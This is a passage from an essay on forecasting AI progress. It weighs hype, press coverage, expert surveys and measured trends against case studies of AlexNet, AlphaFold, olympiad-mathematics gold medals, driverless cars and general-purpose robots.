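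Website traffic dipped between May and September 2023. Mora-López and his colleagues suspect that university holidays caused the dip, since many users were students. If so, a forecaster who took it for disillusionment would have been wrong. The researchers call their study exploratory, and it covers one technology that was still changing quickly.

These tests measure expectations, investment and adoption, not capability. A technology can improve while buyers lose interest because it costs too much, and it can spread without improving if its price falls. Even a perfectly reliable hype cycle would therefore be little help in predicting when a system will be able to do something new.

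People could also produce the curve by reacting to one another. *Modeling Hype* describes a computer model in which expectations, media attention and technical progress all affect each other. In preliminary simulations, expectations overshot much as the hype cycle describes, though the paper calls the evidence for such cycles in real technologies mixed. If expectations can rise and fall in this way, their recovery after a slump doesn't necessarily mean the technology has matured.

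### LK-99

Attention can surge before anyone knows whether a result is real, as it did with the superconductor claim of 2023. On 22 July, Lee, Kim and Kwon announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) lists their main evidence, including a sharp drop in electrical resistance at about 400 kelvin and a video of a sample partly levitating over a magnet. The claim was news whether or not it was true, because a room-temperature superconductor would be extremely useful.

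Other laboratories began making samples within days. Kumar, Karn and Awana (2023) opened *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* with the hope that "copper has done the magic once again", referring to the copper-based ceramics that broke the temperature record in the 1980s. They followed the published heat treatment and found no bulk superconductivity at room temperature. *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023) reported a second attempt, which used improved starting materials and found no sign of it either.

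*Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (2026) cites 15 papers on failed replications from the first two months of the episode and 16 theoretical papers on how LK-99 might superconduct. The surge in attention therefore came with a surge in papers, about half of which tried to explain an effect that did not exist.

*Investigation into the nature behind the interesting half levitation behavior* (2023) cites two *Nature* articles from that summer. The first article's headline called LK-99 "an online sensation" and said replication efforts were falling short, and the second article reported that it wasn't a superconductor. By November, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* had traced the strange measurements to copper sulfide, an impurity that changes phase when heated.

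The replications were far better evidence than the coverage. Suppose a forecaster gave the claim a 10% chance of being true. Journalists covered it before they could know whether it was true, so the coverage had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and left her estimate at 10%. Now suppose that half of all replications would fail even if the claim were true, because the material is hard to make, and that all would fail if it were false. Each independent failure halves the odds, and five failures reduce the chance from 10% to about 0.3%. The real failures were not fully independent, because the laboratories worked from the same recipe and a missing step could have made them all fail. Finding the impurity therefore mattered, because it explained the original measurements as well as the failures.

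### Newspaper coverage of AI since 1986

Fast and Horvitz studied a much longer record, more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned artificial intelligence or robots. Three paid workers judged each paragraph for its relevance to AI, its optimism and the hopes or fears it expressed. Fast and Horvitz then divided the number of relevant articles each year by the total number the newspaper published that year.

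The newspaper's coverage of AI fell during the "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest that began in 1987, and reached its lowest point in 1995. Chess programs kept gaining about 50 rating points a year as coverage fell. Anyone who judged AI's prospects by this coverage would have been most pessimistic two years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

Coverage then rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz are unsure why. Neural networks had begun to work better on language and perception, but the newspaper had also run a front-page story about a meeting of AI scientists at Asilomar in California. The rise came three years before AlexNet's famous result, so a forecaster who had read it as a sign of progress in image recognition would have been right, though the rise may have had another cause. One fall and one rise in thirty years are far too few to estimate a likelihood ratio.

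The tone of the articles was even less informative, because optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one throughout the thirty years, in both the boom and the winter. Complaints about AI's lack of progress varied more, but they peaked in 1988, after the industry had already run into trouble, and many of the later articles on the subject looked back at past disappointments.

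Coverage and progress diverged again in August 2024. Coverage grew more negative, but by Epoch AI's index, the best models had been improving almost twice as fast since April as before. Goldman described the turn against generative AI on 6 August, during a sell-off in technology shares. *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* followed on the 16th and The Economist's article on the 19th. On the 21st, BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported that Gartner had moved generative AI past the peak of its hype cycle.

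Much the same events probably prompted all four gloomy assessments, which appeared in just over two weeks, so they are weaker evidence than four independent assessments would be. They were also mostly about hype and profits. eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough* (2025) quotes the reasons Gartner gave a year later, when it moved generative AI further down the curve. Organizations had spent an average of $1.9 million on it in 2024, and fewer than 30% of the people leading AI work said their chief executives were happy with the return. Gartner also described companies that couldn't find suitable uses or skilled staff. All of this could be true even if the models were improving faster than before.

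### Do forecasters follow the news?

AI researchers' forecasts changed at the same time as the headlines after ChatGPT's release, so they may not be an independent check on the press. In the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts repeated its 2016 questions about when machines would outperform people at every task (high-level machine intelligence) and when they could automate every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) gives the later results. The table shows the years by which researchers gave each a 50% chance of happening.

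| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI doing every task moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although language models improved enormously. It then moved by 13 years in little more than a year. ChatGPT was released and drew wide attention between the last two surveys, so attention is a plausible cause of the larger shift.

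But OpenAI also released GPT-4 between those surveys, in March 2023. Researchers could test it and find that it did things its predecessors couldn't, which gave them new evidence in addition to the press coverage. However, the acceleration on Epoch AI's index began only in 2024, so a researcher who had been following the trend closely in 2022 would have found little in that index to justify a change of 13 years. Many researchers work on narrow problems and may not have been following it. ChatGPT may have been their first good look at what language models could do, in which case attention helped by making them examine evidence they had overlooked.

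The forecast dates for automating every occupation suggest that some of the movement is noise. They shifted 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, while AI was improving, and then 48 years earlier. Neither progress nor press coverage easily explains the first shift. The 2016 survey also showed that a question's wording alone can move the answer by decades.

A more recent survey gives a similar date. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of such AI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). The two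 surveys had different respondents and definitions, so these dates can't show whether expectations have moved since 2023.

The institute found that the median expert was underestimating progress on benchmarks, whereas we would expect short-term forecasts to be too bold if experts had been overexcited by the news. So the researchers who moved their predicted dates earlier in 2023 were at least moving in the direction that later results supported, whatever their reasons. A better test of the influence of news would follow researchers in two subfields with similar measured progress, only one of which had made headlines. If only the researchers in the publicized subfield moved their dates earlier, press attention would be the likely cause.

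### When attention brings money and people

The best reason to take press coverage seriously is that it can help cause a breakthrough. Wilson notes that good public communication encourages support for research funding and reaches students who may become researchers. Investors and officials read the news too. Esade reports that AI startups took a growing share of venture capital even as overall venture funding slowed, though investors may have been responding more to the products than to the press.

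Attention can quickly direct research effort, as it did with LK-99. Without that attention, a claim about an obscure lead-based compound might have waited years for 15 replication attempts. The extra effort sped up the refutation, but it would have confirmed a true result just as fast.

Cotton-Barratt's model gives an idea of how much a forecast should change when attention really does increase effort. Take a long-established field where cumulative effort grows by 11% a year, and suppose the problem could need up to a thousand times the effort so far. Over the next five years, cumulative effort would grow 1.69-fold, and the chance of success would be

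log 1.69 ÷ log 1,000 ≈ 7.6%

If a surge in attention led funders to double yearly effort immediately, cumulative effort would grow 2.37-fold, and the chance would rise to 12.5%. The increase is worthwhile, but it assumes the doubling lasts all five years and none of the money goes to higher salaries for the same people.

The effect may also take a long time. According to Wilson's summary of Hendler's account of the AI winter, the US government cut its support for AI research in the 1970s, but projects it had already approved continued, so the effects of the cut took five to ten years to appear. New money can also be slow to produce results, since laboratories have to hire and train people before they can do much. AI companies can buy computation faster, provided chips and electricity are available.

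A forecaster who already knows how much a field is spending and hiring should not raise her estimate again because of the press coverage that attracted the money. Coverage is more useful when those figures are missing or a year out of date, as they often are for private companies. In those cases it can be an early sign that effort will rise, and she can check for that rise in job advertisements, new laboratories and equipment orders.

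## What did the record show before past AI breakthroughs and delays?

A forecaster can practise on fields whose outcome she already knows, as long as she uses only what people could have found out at the time. Four AI fields suit the exercise. Image recognition, protein structure prediction and olympiad mathematics each reached a famous result sooner than most forecasters expected, while driverless cars reached the public later than their makers had promised. The same five questions apply to each field:

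- How long had people worked on the problem?
- Was effort surging?
- What was the measured trend?
- How much attention was the field getting?
- What would a forecaster have predicted the year before?

### Image recognition before AlexNet

AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest for programs that label photographs, was a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units. People had worked on such networks for decades. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* cites LeNet, from 1998, as pioneering work on images. An earlier labelling contest, Pascal VOC, began in 2005. Researchers released the ImageNet database only in 2009 and held its first contest in 2010.

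The best program mislabelled 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. A forecaster who expected another 2.4-point improvement would have predicted an error rate of 23.4% for 2012. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, and every other team's was at least 25%.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump in years of earlier progress. On a straight line, it comes to

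(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3 years

The error rate probably doesn't fall in a straight line, because cutting it from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AlexNet was 4 years ahead of the trend if progress is steady in the logarithm of the error rate, and 6 years ahead if progress is steady in one divided by the error rate. (Elsewhere AI Impacts gives AlexNet's error rate as 15.3%, which would add about half a year to the 4-year figure.) None of these figures reaches the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

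That finding is fragile because the two earlier contests provide only one yearly change. AI Impacts calls the shape of the trend before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". One change also can't show how much yearly gains usually varied, so there is no normal variation to compare AlexNet's gain with. If the 2011 winner had improved on 2010 by only half a point, to 27.7%, the same AlexNet result would have been a jump of (27.7 − 16.4) ÷ 0.5 − 1, or about 22 years. No other team got below 25% in 2012, which suggests that the older methods were slowing down and that the one measured change may have been faster than their usual pace.

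Effort on neural networks surged only after the result. According to Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, only one or two attempts in 2012 used deep learning, and almost everyone used it the next year. Someone counting entries by method in 2011 would have seen a neglected approach in an established field, but couldn't have told whether it was neglected because it was hopeless.

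Press coverage of AI had been rising since 2009, but it gave no reason to expect an advance in labelling photographs in particular. The year before AlexNet, a sensible forecast would have been continued modest improvement, with wide uncertainty because the ImageNet contest was so new.

### Protein structure before AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the chain's sequence cheaply, but finding its shape by experiment can take years. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes half a century of attempts to predict the shape from the sequence.

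By the early 1990s several groups believed they were making rapid progress in predicting protein shapes, but some had tested their programs on proteins whose shapes they already knew. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others therefore started CASP, a contest held every two years. Its organizers collect proteins whose shapes are not yet public and give entrants only the sequences. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing who made each prediction.

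CASP's main score measures how many of a model's atoms are close to their true positions. It is the average of the percentages of atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of those positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). If 40% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 70. A random model scores about 20, one with the right overall shape scores about 50, and one that scores above 95 is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

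The first contest went badly. After the second, one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Scores improved until 2002 and then changed little until 2016. In 2016, four years before the solution came, a forecaster who knew only that people had failed for about fifty years could have used the t ÷ (T + t) rule to put the chance of a solution within five years at 5 ÷ 55, or 9%.

#### An early sign in a component

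A measure of one part of the problem, predicting which amino acids touch in the folded protein, gave a better warning. Amino acids far apart on the chain can end up touching, and when one mutates, its partner often does too. Researchers can therefore guess which pairs touch by comparing related proteins from many species, and a good list of these contacts narrows down the possible shapes.

For years, guesses about which parts of a protein touch were poor, partly because of indirect links. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C tend to change together even though they never touch. Around 2010, researchers began to use statistical methods that consider all the pairs at once, which separates direct contacts from indirect ones. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) reports that precision, the share of a program's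 most confident guesses that were right, stayed at about 20% for many years. It then reached 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018, when groups used deep neural networks that treat the table of contacts as an image.

In 2017, a specialist could have seen that precision had nearly doubled in one contest, although overall accuracy had barely improved by the organizers' measure. In *3 = 1 + 2*, Zhou, Litfin and Zhan (2023) argue that earlier progress on parts of the problem had foreshadowed AlphaFold's "unexpected success". They wrote in hindsight, when it was easy to tell which parts had mattered, but the organizers had been publishing the contact results all along.

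#### The jump of 2018

In 2018 the top score for models of the hardest proteins rose from about 40 to over 60. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won with AlphaFold the first time it entered.

Whether this was a discontinuity depends on which years set the trend. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi took the recent contests as his baseline. AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, calculated that AlphaFold had made about 1.8 contests' worth of progress in one. The extra 0.8 of a two-year contest is less than two years. Someone who took the plateau as the baseline would get a very different answer. *Combining cysteine scanning with chemical labeling to map protein-protein interactions* puts the score at about 35 in 2006. If it was about 40 ten years later, the plateau's pace was half a point a year, and the 20-point gain of 2018 was a jump of roughly

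20 ÷ 0.5 − 2 = 38 years

The plateau ended before DeepMind arrived, so AlQuraishi's baseline was the better guide to what would happen next. By his count, results improved about as much between the 2014 and 2016 contests as they did between 2016 and 2018, but the earlier improvement made few headlines, if any. The press reacted to a famous company's victory, so a forecaster who relied on the news would have noticed the change two years late.

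#### What one team changed

The number of contestants did not foreshadow DeepMind's success at CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, in 2018. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP1 - CASP9* archive lists 175 groups and automated servers that submitted three-dimensional models in 2002 and 178 in 2006. The center's *CASP13 in numbers* lists only 107 in 2018, with DeepMind counted as one entrant. AlQuraishi estimates that about ten DeepMind researchers beat a field of one or two hundred researchers.

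AlQuraishi thinks about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from good ideas and half from engineering. DeepMind could afford software specialists and enough computation to try many designs quickly. It also avoided a problem among academic groups, most of which kept their discoveries secret until each contest ended and so learned from one another only every two years. One group, led by Jinbo Xu, had learned to predict distances between amino acids but used a simple program to turn those distances into shapes. Another, led by Yang Zhang, had a sophisticated folding program but gave it cruder information about which amino acids were in contact. Together the two groups might have rivalled AlphaFold. If AlQuraishi is right, the first AlphaFold brought the field to its 2018 level perhaps one contest early.

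The result then attracted more effort. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP14 in numbers* lists 149 entrants with three-dimensional models in 2020, 39% more than in 2018. Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* reports that Microsoft and Tencent also entered, and that about half of the teams mentioned deep learning in their method summaries.

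#### The forecast for 2022 and the result in 2020

After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi extrapolated the trend and suggested that programs might reliably predict the overall shape of proteins in about four years, with an average score of around 85. He cautioned that the trend might not continue without new ideas, and thought some people had left the meeting too optimistic because DeepMind's entry into the field could happen only once. In July 2019, KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind’s Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* also gave an estimate of about four years and used the same 85% standard, which suggests that the estimate came from him.

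In 2020 a redesigned system, AlphaFold2, had a median score of 92.4. It made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, while the first AlphaFold had done so for about a third. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi writes that he had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. His trend fit the rest of the field fairly well, since the next best group in 2020 was about where he had expected the leaders to be in 2022.

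AlphaFold2's result was so far above the others that one assessor said the unknown group had either nearly solved the problem or "cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues, who were assessors, had X-ray data on a protein whose structure they had failed to work out for almost ten years. They entered it as a target because nobody could have looked up the answer. AlphaFold2's prediction was accurate enough for them to solve the structure.

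Extending the trend again from 2020 would have failed for a different reason. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that scores for single proteins rose slightly by 2022 and hardly at all from then to 2024, because the predictions already matched experiments to within about the experiments' own uncertainty. Other problems called "protein folding" remained open. AlphaFold2 predicted a protein's final shape, but AlQuraishi thought that explaining how the protein reaches it might take another 5, 10 or 100 years.

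### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly six-problem contest for school students, with each problem worth seven points. Some AI researchers had proposed winning a gold medal as a challenge for machines. In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky used this challenge to make their disagreement about AI progress concrete. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects fairly gradual progress, while Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expects more sudden changes.

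| Forecaster | Date | Chance of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Early 2022 | 8% |
| Yudkowsky | Late 2021 | At least 16% |
| Superforecasters in a tournament | 2022 | 2.3% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | 8.6% |

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives the first two figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the two groups' olympiad forecasts. Some members of the public were far more hopeful. One commenter on Christiano's post had just bet a play-money prediction market down from 58% to 40%.

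#### Why the odds were low

Christiano's first figure was under 4%. He raised it after looking up real problems and the scores that had earned gold, because he found that a program might win gold without being a good mathematician. Contestants can sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems. Two are usually easy, and computers can solve many geometry problems by turning them into algebra.

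A machine would also have four chances, in the contests from 2022 to 2025, to get a set of problems that suited it. If it had a 15% chance of winning each year, its chance of winning at least once would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. Christiano was more confident that AI would not solve the hardest problems, and put the chance that it would solve the single hardest one at 4%.

The forecast also depended on whether anyone would seriously try. Christiano estimated that a program would have a 50% chance of solving one hard type of problem if a group made a "serious effort", and he expected investment in theorem proving to rise with it. Little of that effort was visible at first. In January 2023, Jason Rute called the olympiad challenge "more of an idea than a concrete plan" in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, a forum for users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

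It helps to forecast the effort and the result separately. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a leading laboratory will make a serious attempt, and a 40% chance that such an attempt will succeed. If nobody will win gold without one, the chance of gold is

0.2 × 0.4 = 8%

These numbers are invented, but someone who believed them could reasonably give Christiano's 8% without thinking the problem very hard. Under these assumptions, the forecast should rise from 8% to 40% when a laboratory announces that it is trying, even before any system has solved a problem. The superforecasters' 2.3% is harder to explain this way. Even if they thought a serious attempt was only 20% likely, they must have expected it to fail almost nine times in ten.

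#### The results

In 2024 Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, which was silver-medal level and one point below gold. The system took two to three days, far longer than students get, as The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) notes. By the summer of 2024, a forecaster therefore knew that a serious effort existed and had nearly succeeded, and the forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were badly out of date.

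The evidence was still mixed a year later. Just before the 2025 olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that the best general-purpose models could solve only two of the six problems in a similar American contest. Google and OpenAI then announced that experimental language models had each solved five of the six olympiad problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal.

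This result only just crossed the threshold for gold, which was 35 points, so the companies needed all five of the problems their models solved. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that those five were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. If the organizers had chosen two very hard problems instead of one, the same models would probably have missed gold, and many people would have concluded that AI had made little progress since 2024.

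In July 2026 AI systems got perfect scores at the maths olympiad, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported on one of these models, from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English). Huawei announced a perfect score for another, and an American investor said that four more models had scored 42 out of 42. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), the olympiad's organizers graded only the two Chinese entries, while AI agents graded the investor's test. His results are therefore weaker evidence, though they are consistent with the officially graded ones.

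#### Scoring the forecasters

Christiano proposed to score the disagreement in bits, by taking the logarithm to base 2 of the ratio between the two forecasts. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky

log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit

and no gold medal would earn Christiano log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted them equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. Christiano later agreed that this was too large a change for a question neither of them had studied closely. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster sees about one in twelve of her 8% events happen.

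They also had to agree on what counted as the event. According to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a copy of the prediction market's page, people argued about whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. Christiano had used both deadlines during the conversation. He meant an AI that was built before the contest and met the conditions of the original challenge. A company's announcement did not settle whether an AI had met those conditions.

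On four AI questions in the tournament, including the one about the olympiad, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million, so general pessimism about technology can't explain their low forecasts for AI. On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend.

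### Driverless cars

Engineers had built experimental driverless cars long before 2004, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for them across the Mojave Desert. The course was 142 miles long, and the best vehicle travelled about seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles. In 2007 six finished a course through the streets of a disused air base, where they had to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars.

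These contests were far easier than driving for the public, because DARPA had closed the roads to ordinary traffic and a team needed to finish only once. Anyone who judged the field by them would have thought it nearly finished, since its best vehicle had gone from covering 5% of the distance to all of it in eighteen months.

Google began its own project, later the company Waymo, in 2009. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Effort and attention then surged. Carmakers and investors committed tens of billions of dollars, and company announcements regularly made the news. Ford said in 2016 that it would put cars without steering wheels into ride services in 2021. General Motors said in 2017 that it would start a robotaxi service in 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis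 on the road the following year.

None of these companies met its date. General Motors postponed its launch, then stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, closed in 2022.

#### What the measured trend implied

Self-driving cars had a public performance metric, though a poor one. California required companies testing them on its roads to report every *disengagement*, when the human driver took over or the system gave up control. Waymo reported that its average distance between disengagements rose from about 1,200 miles in 2015 to about 11,000 in 2018, roughly doubling every year.

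A forecaster also needed a threshold. Human drivers in the United States have a crash that the police record about once every 480,000 miles. Suppose she treated every disengagement as a crash that the safety driver had prevented, and required the car to do as well as a person. Waymo then needed another 44-fold improvement. At the rate of the previous three years, that would take

log 44 ÷ log 2.1 ≈ 5 years

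which puts the date around 2024. The metric was crude. Many disengagements would not have led to a crash, and companies chose the roads they tested on and decided which events to report. Even so, the calculation gave a date several years later than the companies' announcements.

Much of the difference between cars and the other three fields comes from how reliable cars must be. AlexNet made its developers famous with a 16% error rate, and AlphaFold2 was useful despite a few bad predictions because biologists could check them. A car that makes a serious mistake once every thousand miles would complete about 99% of ten-mile trips without one, but a company running 10,000 such trips a day would still have about a hundred serious mistakes daily. A demonstration shows that a car can complete a trip, but showing that it fails less than once in hundreds of thousands of miles takes an enormous amount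 of driving.

#### How late were they?

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By the spring of 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Tesla started a small service in Austin that June, with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car.

Brin's prediction was only about three years too early if the event is that members of the public can ride in a driverless car somewhere. If the event is that driverless taxis carry large numbers of people in several cities, it came around 2024 or 2025, close to the date predicted from the disengagement trend. Musk's million robotaxis had not arrived by 2025, and neither had a car that anyone could buy and send anywhere without supervision. In most of their announcements, the companies did not distinguish clearly between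 these goals. A forecaster who scored them all as "driverless cars" would have combined a modest delay with a much longer one.

### Which indicators separated early from late?

The table collects the answers. "The year before" means 2019 for protein structure and 2016 to 2019 for driverless cars, when companies were promising a service soon.

| Question | Image recognition | Protein structure | Olympiad mathematics | Driverless cars |
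|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long had people worked on it? | Decades, with two ImageNet contests | About fifty years, with CASP since 1994 | Little dedicated work before 2022 | Decades, with DARPA contests since 2004 |
| Was effort surging? | Not on neural networks | Yes, after DeepMind's entry in 2018 | Yes, at the leading AI companies | Yes, very strongly |
| What was the measured trend? | Error fell from 28% to 26% | Flat until 2016, then steep | Four of six problems solved in 2024 | Miles between disengagements doubled yearly |
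| How much attention was there? | Little | A great deal after 2018 | Some, after the 2024 silver-medal score | A great deal |
| What was the forecast the year before? | About 23% error | Overall shapes by about 2022 | Gold within reach | Robotaxi services in one to five years |
| What happened? | 16.4% error in 2012 | Median score of 92.4 in 2020 | Gold in 2025 | First public service in 2020, several cities by 2025 |

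Neither a field's age nor the attention it received distinguished the breakthroughs that came earlier than forecast from the one that came late. The breakthrough in protein structure prediction came earlier than forecast despite half a century of failure, and both AlphaFold2 and driverless cars, the late case, followed years of headlines. Effort surged before the olympiad gold and AlphaFold2, but also before the missed robotaxi dates. In image recognition, effort on neural networks surged after the breakthrough.

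A steep recent trend was no better a guide to whether a breakthrough or a delay would follow. Protein structure prediction scores rose quickly before AlphaFold2, but so did the distance self-driving cars travelled between disengagements before the companies missed their target dates. AlexNet arrived after a year of modest improvement.

The tests matched the goal more closely in the fields that had breakthroughs than in driverless cars. In ImageNet, CASP and the olympiad, outsiders set the problems, kept the answers hidden and scored everyone the same way. A good score on these tests was the event people were trying to forecast. Driverless cars had passed DARPA's tests by 2007, but those measured only a small part of the task. After that, the companies reported their own results from roads they had chosen. Rapid progress on a partial test is a reason to ask what the test leaves out before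 using the trend to predict a date.

Extending the measured trend was useful for judging both breakthroughs and delays, though it never gave the exact date. It put AlexNet's result about three years too late, though that record may be too short to trust, and the prediction of proteins' overall shapes two years too late. For driverless cars, it was more accurate than the announcements.

These four cases can illustrate the method but can't validate it, because they are famous and were easy to choose knowing their outcomes. Hindsight also helped set the threshold for driverless cars, since a forecaster in 2018 could have required a car ten times as safe as a human driver and predicted a date more than three years later.

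With only one late arrival among the four, an indicator can also seem to work by luck. Suppose the answers to some yes-or-no question were random. There are 16 possible sets of answers for four fields, and in two of them the three early fields have one answer and driverless cars have the other. A useless question would therefore separate the groups perfectly one time in eight. With five useless questions, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

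1 − (7 ÷ 8)⁵ ≈ 49%

The match between test and goal deserves even more suspicion, because it was not one of the five original questions and is noticeable only when comparing the finished histories. It has a plausible mechanism, so it is worth testing on other fields.

Such a test would need many fields, chosen before anyone knew their outcomes, including those that had no breakthrough. A component measure may have doubled in some largely forgotten field, as contact precision did in 2016, with no breakthrough afterwards. Without those cases, nobody can say how often that kind of early sign is a false alarm.

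## Are general-purpose robots near a breakthrough?

A general-purpose robot would do many kinds of physical work in places it had never seen. Researchers have been trying to build one for decades, and effort, output and attention have all risen sharply in the past few years. The outcome is still unknown, so a forecaster can't adjust her methods to fit it.

She first needs an event that people can check. Suppose she asks whether, by the end of 2031, one model of robot will complete at least 90% of its attempts at each of ten ordinary chores, such as making a bed, unloading a dishwasher and wiping a table. Outsiders must run the test in at least 30 homes the robot has never entered, with objects it has never handled. The robot must work without human help and take no more than three times as long as a person would.

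Whether general-purpose robots seem near a breakthrough depends heavily on the standard. One company says it has already met a looser one, completing half of all attempts at three chores. A robot that passed the stricter test could still fail up to one chore in ten, so it might be no closer to working in ordinary homes than driverless cars were to driving on ordinary streets when they finished their first demonstration courses.

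### Sixty-five years of attempts

*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, traces work on manipulation (handling objects) back to 1961. That year Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, described a computer-controlled arm and hand that picked up and stacked blocks. Engineers developed a gripper with two parallel fingers in the mid-1960s, and it is still the most common kind of robot hand. Progress was slow enough that the expert on robotic grasping gave one of the lowest estimates in Hanson's survey.

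The surge is clear in the field's output. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 programs that control robot arms, most of them neural networks meant to handle many tasks. Judging by the papers cited for them, 17 of the programs date from 2026 and ten from 2025. Benchmark builders look for recent systems, so this count exaggerates the surge, but it would be hard to explain without one.

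Funding has also surged, at least at some companies. Figure, a Californian humanoid robot company, raised over $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, according to Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation*. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the company also says it has committed $3.5 billion to computation for training its models. These figures cover only one company, so they can't show how fast the whole field's effort is growing.

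Five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, and factories installed over 600,000 that year, but Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that these figures don't count humanoids or robots that use the latest AI specifically. BMW's trial of a Figure humanoid is more relevant. Over ten months, the robot placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. It did one job in one factory, where BMW had added safety barriers.

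Other deployments also depend on familiar surroundings or human help. In May 2026 a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse take about 40 seconds to move each box (*Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon*, 2026). Its maker, Galbot, said newer robots were twice as fast, but the company had to retrain the robot for every new product. 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot whose owners can book a remote human operator for difficult chores. China accounted for 97% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’*, but shipment figures don't measure what the robots can do.

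### How well robots do in unfamiliar settings

Good performance data are scarce because testing robots is slow. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which ran more than 700 trials for each of three tasks, calls most published evaluations narrow and says they usually involve fewer than 15 trials at a time. If a robot succeeds in 12 of 15 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%.

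Tests in simulation are cheaper, but *RoboLab* (2026) warns that scores on fixed sets of simulated tasks soon reach the maximum, and that popular benchmarks often use nearly identical scenes for training and testing. Larger tests on real robots don't always measure progress either. *RoboArena* (2025) tested seven programs in 4,284 trials at seven universities, but it mainly compared programs in pairs to rank them, and a ranking doesn't show how far the best program is from 90%.

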